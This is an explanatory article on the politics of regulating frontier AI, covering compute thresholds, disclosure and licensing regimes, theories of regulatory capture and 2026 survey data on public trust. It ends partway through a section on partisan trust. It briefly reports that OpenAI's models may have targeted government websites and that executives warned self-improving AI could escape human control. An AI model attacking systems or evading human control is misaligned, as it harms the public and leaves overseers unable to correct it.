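# Public trust in government and the politics of regulating frontier AI

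## Who makes the rules for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that develop them. Older AI systems mostly did one job, such as sorting photographs, but general-purpose models can write, program, analyse data and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. Governments began to debate special rules for frontier AI in 2023, soon after OpenAI's ChatGPT made the technology famous. Part of the debate is about the dangers of cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The rest is about who should have the power to write and enforce the rules, as many people doubt that their government will do it well.

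### Which models, and whose

New models keep surpassing old ones, so a law that listed the models it covers would soon be out of date. Most legislators instead define coverage by the amount of computation used to train a model. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its data well. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), and so does a draft national law that members of both US parties released in June 2026.

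That is a hundred trillion trillion operations. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs about 10¹⁵ a second at best and would need more than 3,000 years. A hundred thousand of them, running at 40% of their peak, would need about a month. Hardly anyone can pay for that many chips as well as the researchers and the failed experiments. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of frontier AI rules and concluded that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and capital to keep developing frontier AI. According to Newsday, "frontier labs" usually means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese developers are at or near the same level.

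Computation is a rough proxy. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Developers rarely publish their training figures, so the true numbers are almost certainly higher. A worse problem is that a small model may also be dangerous. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for about $6 million. The experiments that led up to R1 seem to have cost far more, but a threshold based on the final training run would miss a model like it.

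The American state laws add a second threshold, based on revenue. A developer that brings in more than $500 million a year is a "large frontier developer" and has the full set of duties, while a smaller company that trains a model of the same size has fewer.

### What a government can do

The available tools differ mainly in how much power they give officials, and disclosure duties give them the least. The company must publish how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, with trade secrets blacked out, and report serious incidents to the authorities. California gives developers 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Many disclosure laws also protect employees who report violations. But most of what the public learns about a company still comes from the company itself.

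Some people therefore want outside testing, in which a government laboratory or private auditor examines the model or the developer's safety work. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who helped draft the European Union's code of practice for these models, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". Legislators disagree about whether to require outside testing. CSIS found that California and New York ask developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, while the Illinois bill requires an audit. The European code requires outside evaluation but exempts developers whose model is similar to one already judged safe or who cannot find a qualified evaluator.

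Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. Neither the European Union nor any American state has adopted a general licence of this kind. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 imposes no licensing or pre-clearance, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

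Liability works through the courts, usually after the event. The law sets a standard of care, and a developer that falls short of it pays damages or a fine. Senate negotiators were discussing a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). How well liability deters developers depends on the size of the penalty. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the companies at the frontier.

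The same negotiators were considering a power to block the release of a model that the government judges unsafe, with a right for the company to challenge the decision in federal court, but they had not published a text. In a sense, the US government had already improvised such a power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could access its Fable and Mythos models. In response, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). When lawyers first analysed the directive for Just Security's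 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government had not published it, and the public knew of it through Anthropic.

Finally, a government can own the chips, the models, or shares in the companies. California has a mild version of this, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Full public ownership would replace the problem of controlling a company that knows more than its regulator with a different one, because the state would hold both the technology and the power to police it.

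### Trust in whom, to do what

Whether someone welcomes these powers depends on what they distrust. General trust in government is the expectation that public institutions mostly do what is right, whatever the subject. Trust in a government's competence to regulate AI is the narrower belief that officials understand the models, can hire people who do, and can keep up. Trust in its motives is the belief that officials will use their powers for citizens, and not for a party, a donor or their own agency. A person can easily have one of these kinds of trust without another. Someone may rely on the tax office and the food inspectors but doubt that a legislature understands neural networks. Another person may think the National Security Agency is able to test a model but worry about what it would do with the results.

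Trust in AI is separate from trust in government and may have the opposite effect on support for regulation. Many people think both AI systems and the government are unreliable or dangerous, so their distrust of AI gives them a reason to want more regulation while their distrust of government gives them a reason to want less.

"Trust in government to regulate AI" is the belief that public authorities will make and enforce AI rules competently and in citizens' interest. Survey questions often combine these two judgments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", compared with an average of 54% across the countries surveyed. A respondent who answers no might be thinking of incompetence or corruption, which have different remedies. More staff and better laboratories would help with incompetence.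 People who suspect officials' motives will want courts, published decisions and limits on lobbying, and may think a larger agency would make the problem worse.

### Who holds the power

In the United States, Congress can pass national laws, the president can direct federal agencies under existing law, and each state can regulate companies that do business there. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. The president's June order created a voluntary system in which companies may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). A classified testing process determines which models qualify, so outsiders cannot check the threshold (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Another order and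 an accord with the industry followed on 29 September, when the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

The binding American rules on frontier safety come from the states. California's SB 53, a disclosure law, has applied since January 2026. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois legislature passed its own bill, SB 315, in 2026. The federal position may change soon. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), and Senate Democrats are already debating how to set up guardrails quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

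The states keep this role only as long as Congress lets them. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also expressly forbid states to legislate on a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal law can instead set minimum requirements that states may add to, or maximum requirements that they may not exceed. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the *development* of AI models, but leave them free to regulate how people use the models. Its sponsors listed the California, New York and Illinois safety laws among those it would "federalize", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

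Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from having to follow fifty different sets of state rules. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turns the present floor into a "federal ceiling" while the technology is still changing fast. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a state law about chatbots may look like a rule on use, but a court might call it a rule on development if complying with it means retraining the model.

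In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the member governments adopt them. Their AI Act of 2024 applies to developers who offer models anywhere in the Union. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Commission's AI Office can also designate smaller models for these duties. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine model developers was scheduled to begin a year later. As written, the Act is the broadest of the Western regimes because it applies to more models than any US state law does and covers harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

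The United Kingdom has so far relied on existing regulators and voluntary cooperation instead of a statute on frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models with the developers' agreement, and the regulators for data protection, competition and communications apply existing laws. A government with a majority in Parliament could pass a frontier AI statute with few obstacles.

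China's central government makes binding rules without an independent legislature or courts to check it. The Cyberspace Administration and several ministries have regulated generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These requirements are closer to a licence than anything in force in the West, but they mainly target the content that services provide to the public, and they set no computation threshold for catastrophic risk.

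### Three claims about the politics

The question of who makes the rules for frontier AI became more important in 2026. That year, OpenAI acknowledged that its models might have targeted government websites. Newsweek also reported in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that chief executives had joined whistleblowers in warning that unrestrained self-improving AI could escape human control.

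One common claim is that the public wants AI controlled but distrusts those who would control it. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans favoured safety guardrails. The share who trusted their government to regulate responsibly was 31%. These figures are compatible, since people can want regulation and doubt that their government will do it well. The political effect of this distrust depends on whether it leads people to support fewer rules, or only different rules and different enforcers.

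Some critics also claim that regulation protects incumbents, the companies already established in the market. Safety reports and audits cost money, and if the cost does not shrink with the size of the company, it is a greater burden for newcomers, which economists call an entry barrier. OpenAI's early support for licensing made this claim somewhat more plausible. The thresholds in newer laws weaken it because they exempt most small companies, though not one that grows large enough to compete at the frontier.

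Other critics think the companies' influence shows in the rules that are missing. They claim that governments follow companies more than citizens. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed while bills close to existing industry practice became law, and that New York dropped compulsory outside testing after fierce opposition. That fits the claim, but legislators may instead have concluded that the heavier bills were badly designed. Cases in which most citizens disagreed with the companies are a better test of the claim.

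The last two claims are both about regulatory capture, a policy outcome against the public interest that results from an industry's influence on policymakers. A single law could support both claims, even though they sound like opposites and people who hold one often dismiss the other. An example would be a mild national standard that costs a large developer almost nothing, costs a newcomer a good deal, and preempts every stricter state law.

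## Theories of why regulation serves companies or citizens

A mild national standard that preempts stricter state laws might be a sensible compromise or a favor to the largest developers, and it is hard to tell which from the text of the law. Economists and political scientists have argued about similar cases since the 1960s, mostly in the regulation of railways, airlines, banks and medicines. Their theories differ on who will ask for AI rules, who will oppose them and what the rules will contain.

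### Harm to outsiders and hidden information

The traditional case for regulation is that markets sometimes fail in ways that buyers and sellers have no reason to fix. One such failure is an external harm, a cost that falls on someone who took no part in the transaction. For example, patients suffer if a criminal uses an AI model to shut down their hospital's computers. Suppose that $10 million of extra testing would prevent $100 million of expected damage, of which only $5 million would fall on the developer. A developer that counts only its own losses will skip the testing. Courts can give it more reason to test by making it pay for the damage, but it can't pay more than it owns, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

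Ball (2025), who opposes a central AI regulator, still thinks any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the harm from misuse. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law punished only the misuse, the police would have to chase every fraud while the developer had little obligation to prevent the next one, which Ball considers unjust to taxpayers.

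The other market failure is hidden information. A developer knows how carefully it tested a model, but its customers mostly don't. If they can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful one can't charge more for its extra work, and competition pushes both towards carelessness. The usual remedies are compulsory disclosure and outside audits. These work less well for AI than for products like food, because researchers do not fully understand how the models work, which limits what a company can disclose.

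If governments regulate for these reasons, the rules should be stricter for more dangerous models. A model that could help someone build a weapon should face strict rules no matter who makes it, and those rules should tighten when new evidence of danger appears, even if large companies object. But this account assumes that officials will do what they ought to do.

### Why small groups get their way

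Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because those who do nothing benefit as much as those who do the work. The problem is worst in large groups where each person has little at stake.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, predicts that companies like Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to constrain them, because the benefits go to a few companies while the costs are spread across many people. Suppose a rule raises the price of AI services by $3 a year for 100 million people and earns five companies an extra $50 million each. The customers lose $300 million and the companies gain $250 million, so the country as a whole is poorer. Yet hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to save $3, while each company can spend millions on lobbyists and still come out ahead. Five companies will also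 notice if one of them doesn't pay its share of the lobbying. Dickinson would rather rely on the old general law of fraud, contract and injury than write new laws for each technology.

Olson's logic can also predict too *little* regulation, because a safety rule puts its costs on a handful of developers, while its benefit, a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe, goes to everyone. We can use the theory to predict whose wishes will count, but we still have to find out whether those companies want more rules or fewer.

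Laws that burden a few companies for the benefit of everyone sometimes pass. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that they usually need a skilled politician or activist who can use a scandal or crisis to rouse the public. In frontier AI, donors who fund safety advocacy without expecting a private return are another exception to Olson's logic.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

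Stigler turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler did not use the phrase.

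In Stigler's account, the state has a power that even its richest citizens lack, the power to coerce. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes and promote complementary products, or fix prices. Stigler used the American quotas on imported oil to explain why industries often prefer other benefits to cash. The quotas cost the public about $5 billion a year, though half that amount in cash would have pleased the industry as much. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. From this he derived his general hypothesis that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

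Stigler argued that voters let industries win favours from government because they must judge a representative on everything at once, and learning about each small injustice takes more effort than it is worth to them. A representative who refuses ten industries their favours gains ten organised enemies and very few grateful voters. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the idea that the more compact group will organise better. But he called it only a plausible conjecture that concentrated industries can invest more in a campaign for legislation, and noted that nobody had tested Olson's explanation of how lobbying groups survive.

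His evidence was uneven. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new major airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed road carriers fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 15,923 in 1959, while road freight grew enormously. He also compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railway journeys were long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. These three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also tried to predict which states would license barbers, dentists and other occupations first, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. An anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming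 first among the article's weaknesses and gives its most famous line as the main example.

This theory predicts that the frontier AI companies will do well in politics because there are so few of them. They should prefer licences to subsidies that newcomers could share. They might also ask the state to restrict substitutes, such as models that anyone can download and run, and to support complements, such as power stations for data centres. OpenAI called for licences early on, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory it failed to get them.

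Exemptions for small developers are consistent with Stigler's theory, in which small firms have more political influence than their market share would give them. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily consumption and the largest only 3.8%. He found this pattern characteristic of industries with many firms. A theory that allows for both barriers and exemptions is hard to refute, so it has to be tested by who gains from the law as a whole.

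### Politicians who need both sides

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, built a model in 1976 in which the industry rarely gets everything it wants. A politician sets a regulated price to win as much support as possible. Raising the price loses support among consumers but can gain it among producers by increasing their profit. The politician raises the price until one more small increase would lose as much support as it gained.

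The price that wins a politician the most support lies below the price a monopolist would choose. Profit peaks at the monopolist's price, so a small cut costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases consumers. A politician will therefore always make that cut. When competition holds the price down, a small increase may gain more support from producers than it loses from consumers. Peltzman expected the balance to shift towards consumers in booms and towards producers in slumps.

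Applied to the laxity of a safety rule instead of a price, the model predicts that legislators will adopt the precautions that cost companies least relative to the reassurance they give voters, such as laws that require companies to publish what they already do. It also predicts that the rules will tighten when voters take an interest in AI and relax when they lose it, which neither the pure public-interest view nor the pure industry view predicts.

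Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* offers a different explanation of how industries and voters can end up on the same side. Yandle writes that, as a government economist, he was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. He compares the supporters of such rules to the supporters of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove the legal competition for a day. The Baptists give the politician a respectable reason to back the law, the bootleggers supply resources, and the two groups don't need to talk to each other.

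Yandle also considered the regulators' own interests. An official who applies one simple rule to everyone makes fewer decisions that could turn out wrong, and can check compliance more easily. This is why American petrochemical plants had to reduce emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for far less money. A computation threshold of 10²⁶ operations is similarly easy to administer, though it measures danger only roughly. An official who cared only about the public might also choose it for that reason.

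The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. It casts safety advocates, whom it considers mostly sincere, as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It argues that fierce competition gives these developers a motive to seek protection. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind, and the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. The large developers also have a political advantage because future competitors do not exist yet and so can't lobby.

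Companies may have a motive to seek rules that hold back competitors without acting on it. Ball, who shares many of R Street's worries about regulation, says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. And a company's profit from a rule doesn't show that the public-interest argument for it is wrong. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule against releasing it carelessly might be worth having even if it also enriched OpenAI.

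### What a fixed cost does to a newcomer

The argument that regulation protects incumbents mostly comes down to a simple fraction. Let *F* be a compliance cost that is the same for every company, such as the salaries of a team that writes safety reports, and let *R* be a company's annual revenue. The burden is then

*burden = F / R*

If the fixed cost *F* is $5 million, it equals 25% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 million, 1% for one with $500 million, and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. Costs that grow in proportion to revenue take the same share from every company, so the critics' case depends on how much of the cost is fixed.

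Peltzman later made a similar point, that rules can improve health or safety and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective much more easily than small innovators can. The cost of the 2010 US banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market.

If a law exempts companies with revenue below a threshold *T*, the smallest companies bear no burden and have an advantage over everyone else. The heaviest burden, *F / T*, falls on a company whose revenue has just reached the threshold. With the same $5 million cost and a threshold of $500 million, that company pays 1% of its revenue, while a company with $20 billion pays 0.025% and one with $499 million pays nothing. The American state laws exempt smaller developers of frontier models from only some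 duties. A law with this kind of threshold doesn't protect incumbents from small companies, but it may still give them a slight advantage over a company that is about to become a serious rival. It also gives companies just below the threshold a reason to stay there.

Revenue can also be a misleading measure of the burden. If a newcomer has raised $1 billion for chips and researchers but has not yet sold anything, the formula gives an infinite burden, even though $5 million of paperwork would add only half a percent to its spending. An expense that small is unlikely to keep anyone out of the frontier, where chips are the main barrier. But if a licence delayed the newcomer's product by six months, and its investors wanted a return of 10% a year, the wait would cost about $50 million. This is one reason to treat licensing and disclosure separately when asking whether AI regulation protects incumbents.

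Fixed thresholds based on the model also become outdated, Ball argues, because better chips and methods will bring more and more developers under them, including some too small to comply. He would rather regulate companies than models. A revenue threshold partly does this, but the European threshold depends only on computation, so it can cover a developer with little revenue.

### Capture that weakens rules, and how to prove it

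Critics who think AI regulation is too weak need a different theory from Stigler's, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss supplied much of it. Carpenter and Moss (2013) observe in their *Introduction* to a book on preventing capture that people often blame capture when markets or regulations disappoint them. Carpenter explained in ProMarket that he and Moss use the word more strictly, only for regulation that keeps favouring the industry it is supposed to control, at the public's expense.

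Carpenter's chapter on medicines in the Tobin Project's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* is titled "Corrosive Capture?". Corrosive capture makes a rule, or its enforcement, less demanding than the law intended or the public interest requires. In the older theory, companies want strong rules that hurt their rivals, whereas in corrosive capture they want to weaken the rules that apply to them. The remedies are nearly opposite, because repealing a rule removes a barrier to entry in the first case but gives companies what they wanted in the second.

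Capture is also a matter of degree. Moss and Carpenter call it strong if the regulation does the public more harm than good, and weak if the regulation still helps, but less than it could. They suspect most regulatory systems suffer from weak capture and that strong capture is far less common. So an AI safety law that companies had weakened might be worth strengthening, even if nobody could remove their influence entirely.

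Carpenter's standard for proving capture has three parts. The accuser must state what the public interest requires in a form that others can challenge, show that the industry meant to change the policy and acted to do so, and show that the policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. To attribute New York's decision to drop compulsory outside testing to capture, one would have to show that the tests were worth their cost, that the developers worked to remove them, and that legislators would otherwise have kept them. Drafts, lobbying records and comparisons with other states could help. A company's support for the final law would prove little, because companies also support laws that they think are right or that cost them nothing.

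Defining the public interest is the hardest part. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, and asking whether policy follows their purpose. This test works for an agency that ignores its instructions, but it helps little with frontier AI in the United States, where the main fights are about what the statutes should say. Public opinion is an imperfect substitute because citizens can be mistaken about technical matters, and a legislature that overrules them is not necessarily captured.

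### Professions with something to lose

Like AI companies, the professions that AI threatens have a reason to influence an AI regulator. Ball uses public choice theory, which studies officials and politicians as people with their own incentives, to argue that a central regulator could end up serving these professions. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies are among the most powerful interests in American politics, and a regulator with authority over general-purpose models would give them all one place to apply pressure. They might ask it to slow AI development or require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example of such a requirement.

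This is close to what Stigler found in road transport, where the railways used weight limits against trucks. His work on occupations also suggests who might resist. Licensing came later for veterinarians in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers had a common interest in cheap treatment, and people in licensed occupations were generally less likely to work for businesses. Hospitals, banks and other large employers that hope to save money with AI could resist for similar reasons.

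Ball thinks legislatures should settle these conflicts openly, and proposes that government-authorised private bodies compete to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from some lawsuits over misuse by their customers. His objection to a central regulator is serious, but it also applies to legislatures. The Nevada requirement was in a bill, and Stigler's theory was about legislation from the start. A regulator's powers also matter, since an office that can act only on weapons and cyberattacks is of little use to a lawyer who wants less competition. Private certifiers have a capture problem too, because a developer that can choose its examiner may choose a lenient one. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it.

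### Why people who distrust officials may want regulation

Citizens may want regulation even when they know that officials serve companies, professions or themselves. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that low-trust countries regulate more, and presented a model in which people demand regulation even from corrupt officials.

Everyone in the model is either civic or uncivic, and α is the share who are civic. Anyone can start a business, which produces between 0 and 1 unit of output, with every amount equally likely. An uncivic owner's business also does harm *e*, which is greater than 1, for example through pollution or dangerous products. The community votes on whether officials should control who may start a business. The officials come from the same population and can't tell who is civic. A civic official therefore refuses everyone, and an uncivic one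 sells permission. The most profitable bribe is ½, so only uncivic owners who can produce more than that will pay it.

Leaving out a tiny bonus that the model gives to civic owners, the community's output minus the harm is

- without regulation: ½ − (1 − α)*e*
- with regulation: ½(1 − α)²(¾ − *e*)

When *e* is 2 and nobody is civic, the result is −1.5 without regulation and −0.625 with it. Regulation helps in this case even though every official is corrupt, because the bribe keeps out half of the harmful businesses. If everyone is civic, the result is 0.5 without regulation and 0 with it. The community is better off with regulation until about 73% of its members are civic. In the article's words, "Government is bad, but business is worse." Corrupt regulation also rewards people for being uncivic, so one country can remain stuck with low trust and heavy regulation while another keeps high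 trust and light regulation.

This does not necessarily apply to frontier AI. In the model, all uncivic businesses do the same harm, so keeping out any of them helps. But the AI companies that could offer officials the most might also have the most dangerous models, in which case a corrupt regulator would admit the companies it most needed to keep out.

In samples of up to 57 countries, differences in trust account for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally, and about a ninth of the variation in the rigidity of employment law. The relationship disappears among poor countries alone. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to former communist countries that had low trust but had not yet settled into a stable level of regulation. They consider the survey evidence consistent with distrust causing regulation, but not proof of it.

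Their results for individuals matter more for AI. People who distrusted others scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for the government taking more responsibility for providing for people, and those who distrusted companies scored 0.20 points higher. The difference for those who distrusted civil servants was only 0.03 points and was not statistically significant. In the former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about three percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy. These results are decent evidence that distrust of officials need not reduce the demand for government, and weaker evidence that it increases that demand.

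Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, looked more closely at whom people distrust. Using answers from more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries, they combined three questions into a 0-to-1 scale of support for government intervention. People who trusted others in general wanted less intervention if they had more confidence in companies than in the state, and more intervention if they had clearly more confidence in the state. So distrustful people do not always want more regulation, contrary to the simplest reading of Aghion and colleagues.

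Confidence in companies had the larger effect in this study as well. Moving from none to complete confidence in major companies lowered support for intervention by 0.09, while the same change in confidence in the state raised it by only 0.02, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government…*, found the same imbalance across countries, and confidence in companies had a stronger effect in more individualistic cultures. His explanation is that people notice what they take to be bad intentions in business and overlook what regulation might cost, rather than weighing market failures against government failures.

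These studies covered prices, ownership, competition and the general role of the state, so applying their findings to AI is a guess. If AI resembles the rest of the economy, Americans who distrust both their government and the AI companies should mostly support regulation, and a scandal at a developer should move opinion more than a scandal at an agency. But AI could be different, because some of the powers under discussion would give officials access to an unusually powerful technology.

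### Where the predictions differ

Many AI laws fit several of these theories at once. The observations in the table are more useful, because the theories disagree about them.

| What to look at | One prediction | A rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What large developers lobby for | Licences and other costly duties that newcomers can't afford (Stigler) | Weaker duties, later deadlines or no law at all (corrosive capture) |
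| Strict rules that large developers oppose | They pass when there is good evidence of danger (public interest) | They rarely pass, whatever the evidence (Stigler) |
| Rules after public attention fades | They relax, although the danger is the same (Peltzman) | They stay as strict as the danger requires (public interest) |
| Competition after a law with a small-company exemption | Companies just above the threshold struggle or stop growing (fixed costs) | Little changes, because chips cost far more than compliance |
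| What a general AI regulator spends its time on | Protecting licensed professions from AI (Ball) | The models that could do outsiders the most harm (public interest) |
| People who distrust both the government and AI companies | They support regulation about as much as people who distrust only the companies (Czeglédi) | They support it clearly less, because they weigh one distrust against the other |

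## What surveys show about trust in government to regulate AI

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI "effectively". One percent had a great deal and 4% had quite a bit. Another 20% had some, 41% had not too much, 26% had none, and nearly everyone else was unsure. Headlines usually combine the two lowest answers, which gives 67% with little or no confidence. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points.

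When Pew asked the same question in August 2024, the total was 62%. The whole increase since then came from the share of people with no confidence at all, which rose from 21% to 26%. The answers don't show whether people doubted officials' competence or their motives.

### How many people want more regulation

Most Americans still want more regulation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted in February and March 2026. In the survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% thought it had done about the right amount, and 8% thought it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% answered "too little".

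Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a second round of the survey, conducted in June and July with 1,320 people, nearly all of whom had also taken part in the spring. In this round 68% answered "too little", a change small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same months, so the survey could detect a real shift in opinion.

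In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator, a progressive polling group, had found 60% support for more regulation the previous December. Support was nearly as high among frequent AI users, at 62%.

Some polls have produced even larger majorities. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans thought it very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and another 17% somewhat important. In a poll soon afterwards by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important that the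 government keep AI under human control. Questions like these are easy to agree with, and a person who values guardrails may think the existing ones are enough.

The lowest estimate of support for more regulation comes from a 2025 survey of all 50 states by the academic Civic Health and Institutions Project, which Stanford HAI cites. It found that 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third weren't sure. In a 2024 Pew survey, the split was 58% to 21%, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*. Only 1% were unsure in Annenberg's surveys, so the results probably differ partly because some pollsters make it easier to give no opinion. Between two-fifths and two-thirds of Americans seem to want more regulation, and a smaller share want less.

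### Wanting rules but doubting the government

Pew and Annenberg interviewed different people, so nobody can count how many would have given both answers. But simple arithmetic gives a minimum. If 65% of people want more regulation, 35% don't. Even if everyone in that 35% lacks confidence in the government, they account for only 35 of the 67 points. The other 32 must be people who do want more regulation:

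*minimum overlap = 65% + 67% − 100% = 32%*

The true figure could be as high as 65%, and it would be about 44% if the two opinions were unrelated. These figures assume that the two samples describe the same population. They nearly do, since both surveys began on 17 February 2026, although Annenberg interviewed only citizens. Sampling error could move the minimum by about four points in either direction.

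Only 25% of Pew's respondents had even "some" confidence in the government. At least 40% of Americans therefore want more regulation without having even some confidence in the regulator, so most of the demand for AI rules can't come from trust in officials.

By the same arithmetic, at least 51% of Democrats held both views, since 77% wanted more regulation and 74% lacked confidence. The minimum for Republicans is only 14%. Annenberg also asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Respondents preferred the federal government by 52% to 15%, with a third unsure. Democrats chose it more often than Republicans did (57% to 47%), even though the president was a Republican.

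One likely reason is that people also doubt the companies. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. People who expect harm from unregulated companies may prefer a clumsy regulator to none, much as people do in the model from *Regulation and Distrust*.

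People may also judge a rule separately from the officials who will apply it. If a law requires companies to publish their safety tests, people who distrust the agency in charge can still read the results. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, 89% supported requiring companies to publish safety tests for the most powerful systems. The same share supported independent review before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Strong support was 55% for publication and 45% for the power to block. The totals are probably too high, because Verasight asked about one appealing proposal at a time, but the difference is what one would expect if some people want rules but are wary of official discretion.

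It is harder to establish what people doubt about officials. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) includes four focus groups with voters in Ohio and California, who worried mainly that government is slow and lacks expertise. "Our legislators aren't AI experts," said a Democrat from California. These are doubts about competence, but four focus groups are very weak evidence of what a whole country thinks, and a moderator who asked about lobbying might have heard more about motives.

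These totals cannot show whether people who distrust both the government and the companies want regulation less than people who distrust only the companies. Finding out would require each person's answers to all three questions.

### How the parties traded places

Pew found that Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in the government to regulate AI in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, but that Democrats had less confidence by February 2026, when Donald Trump was president. The figures below come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which counts independents with the party they lean towards.

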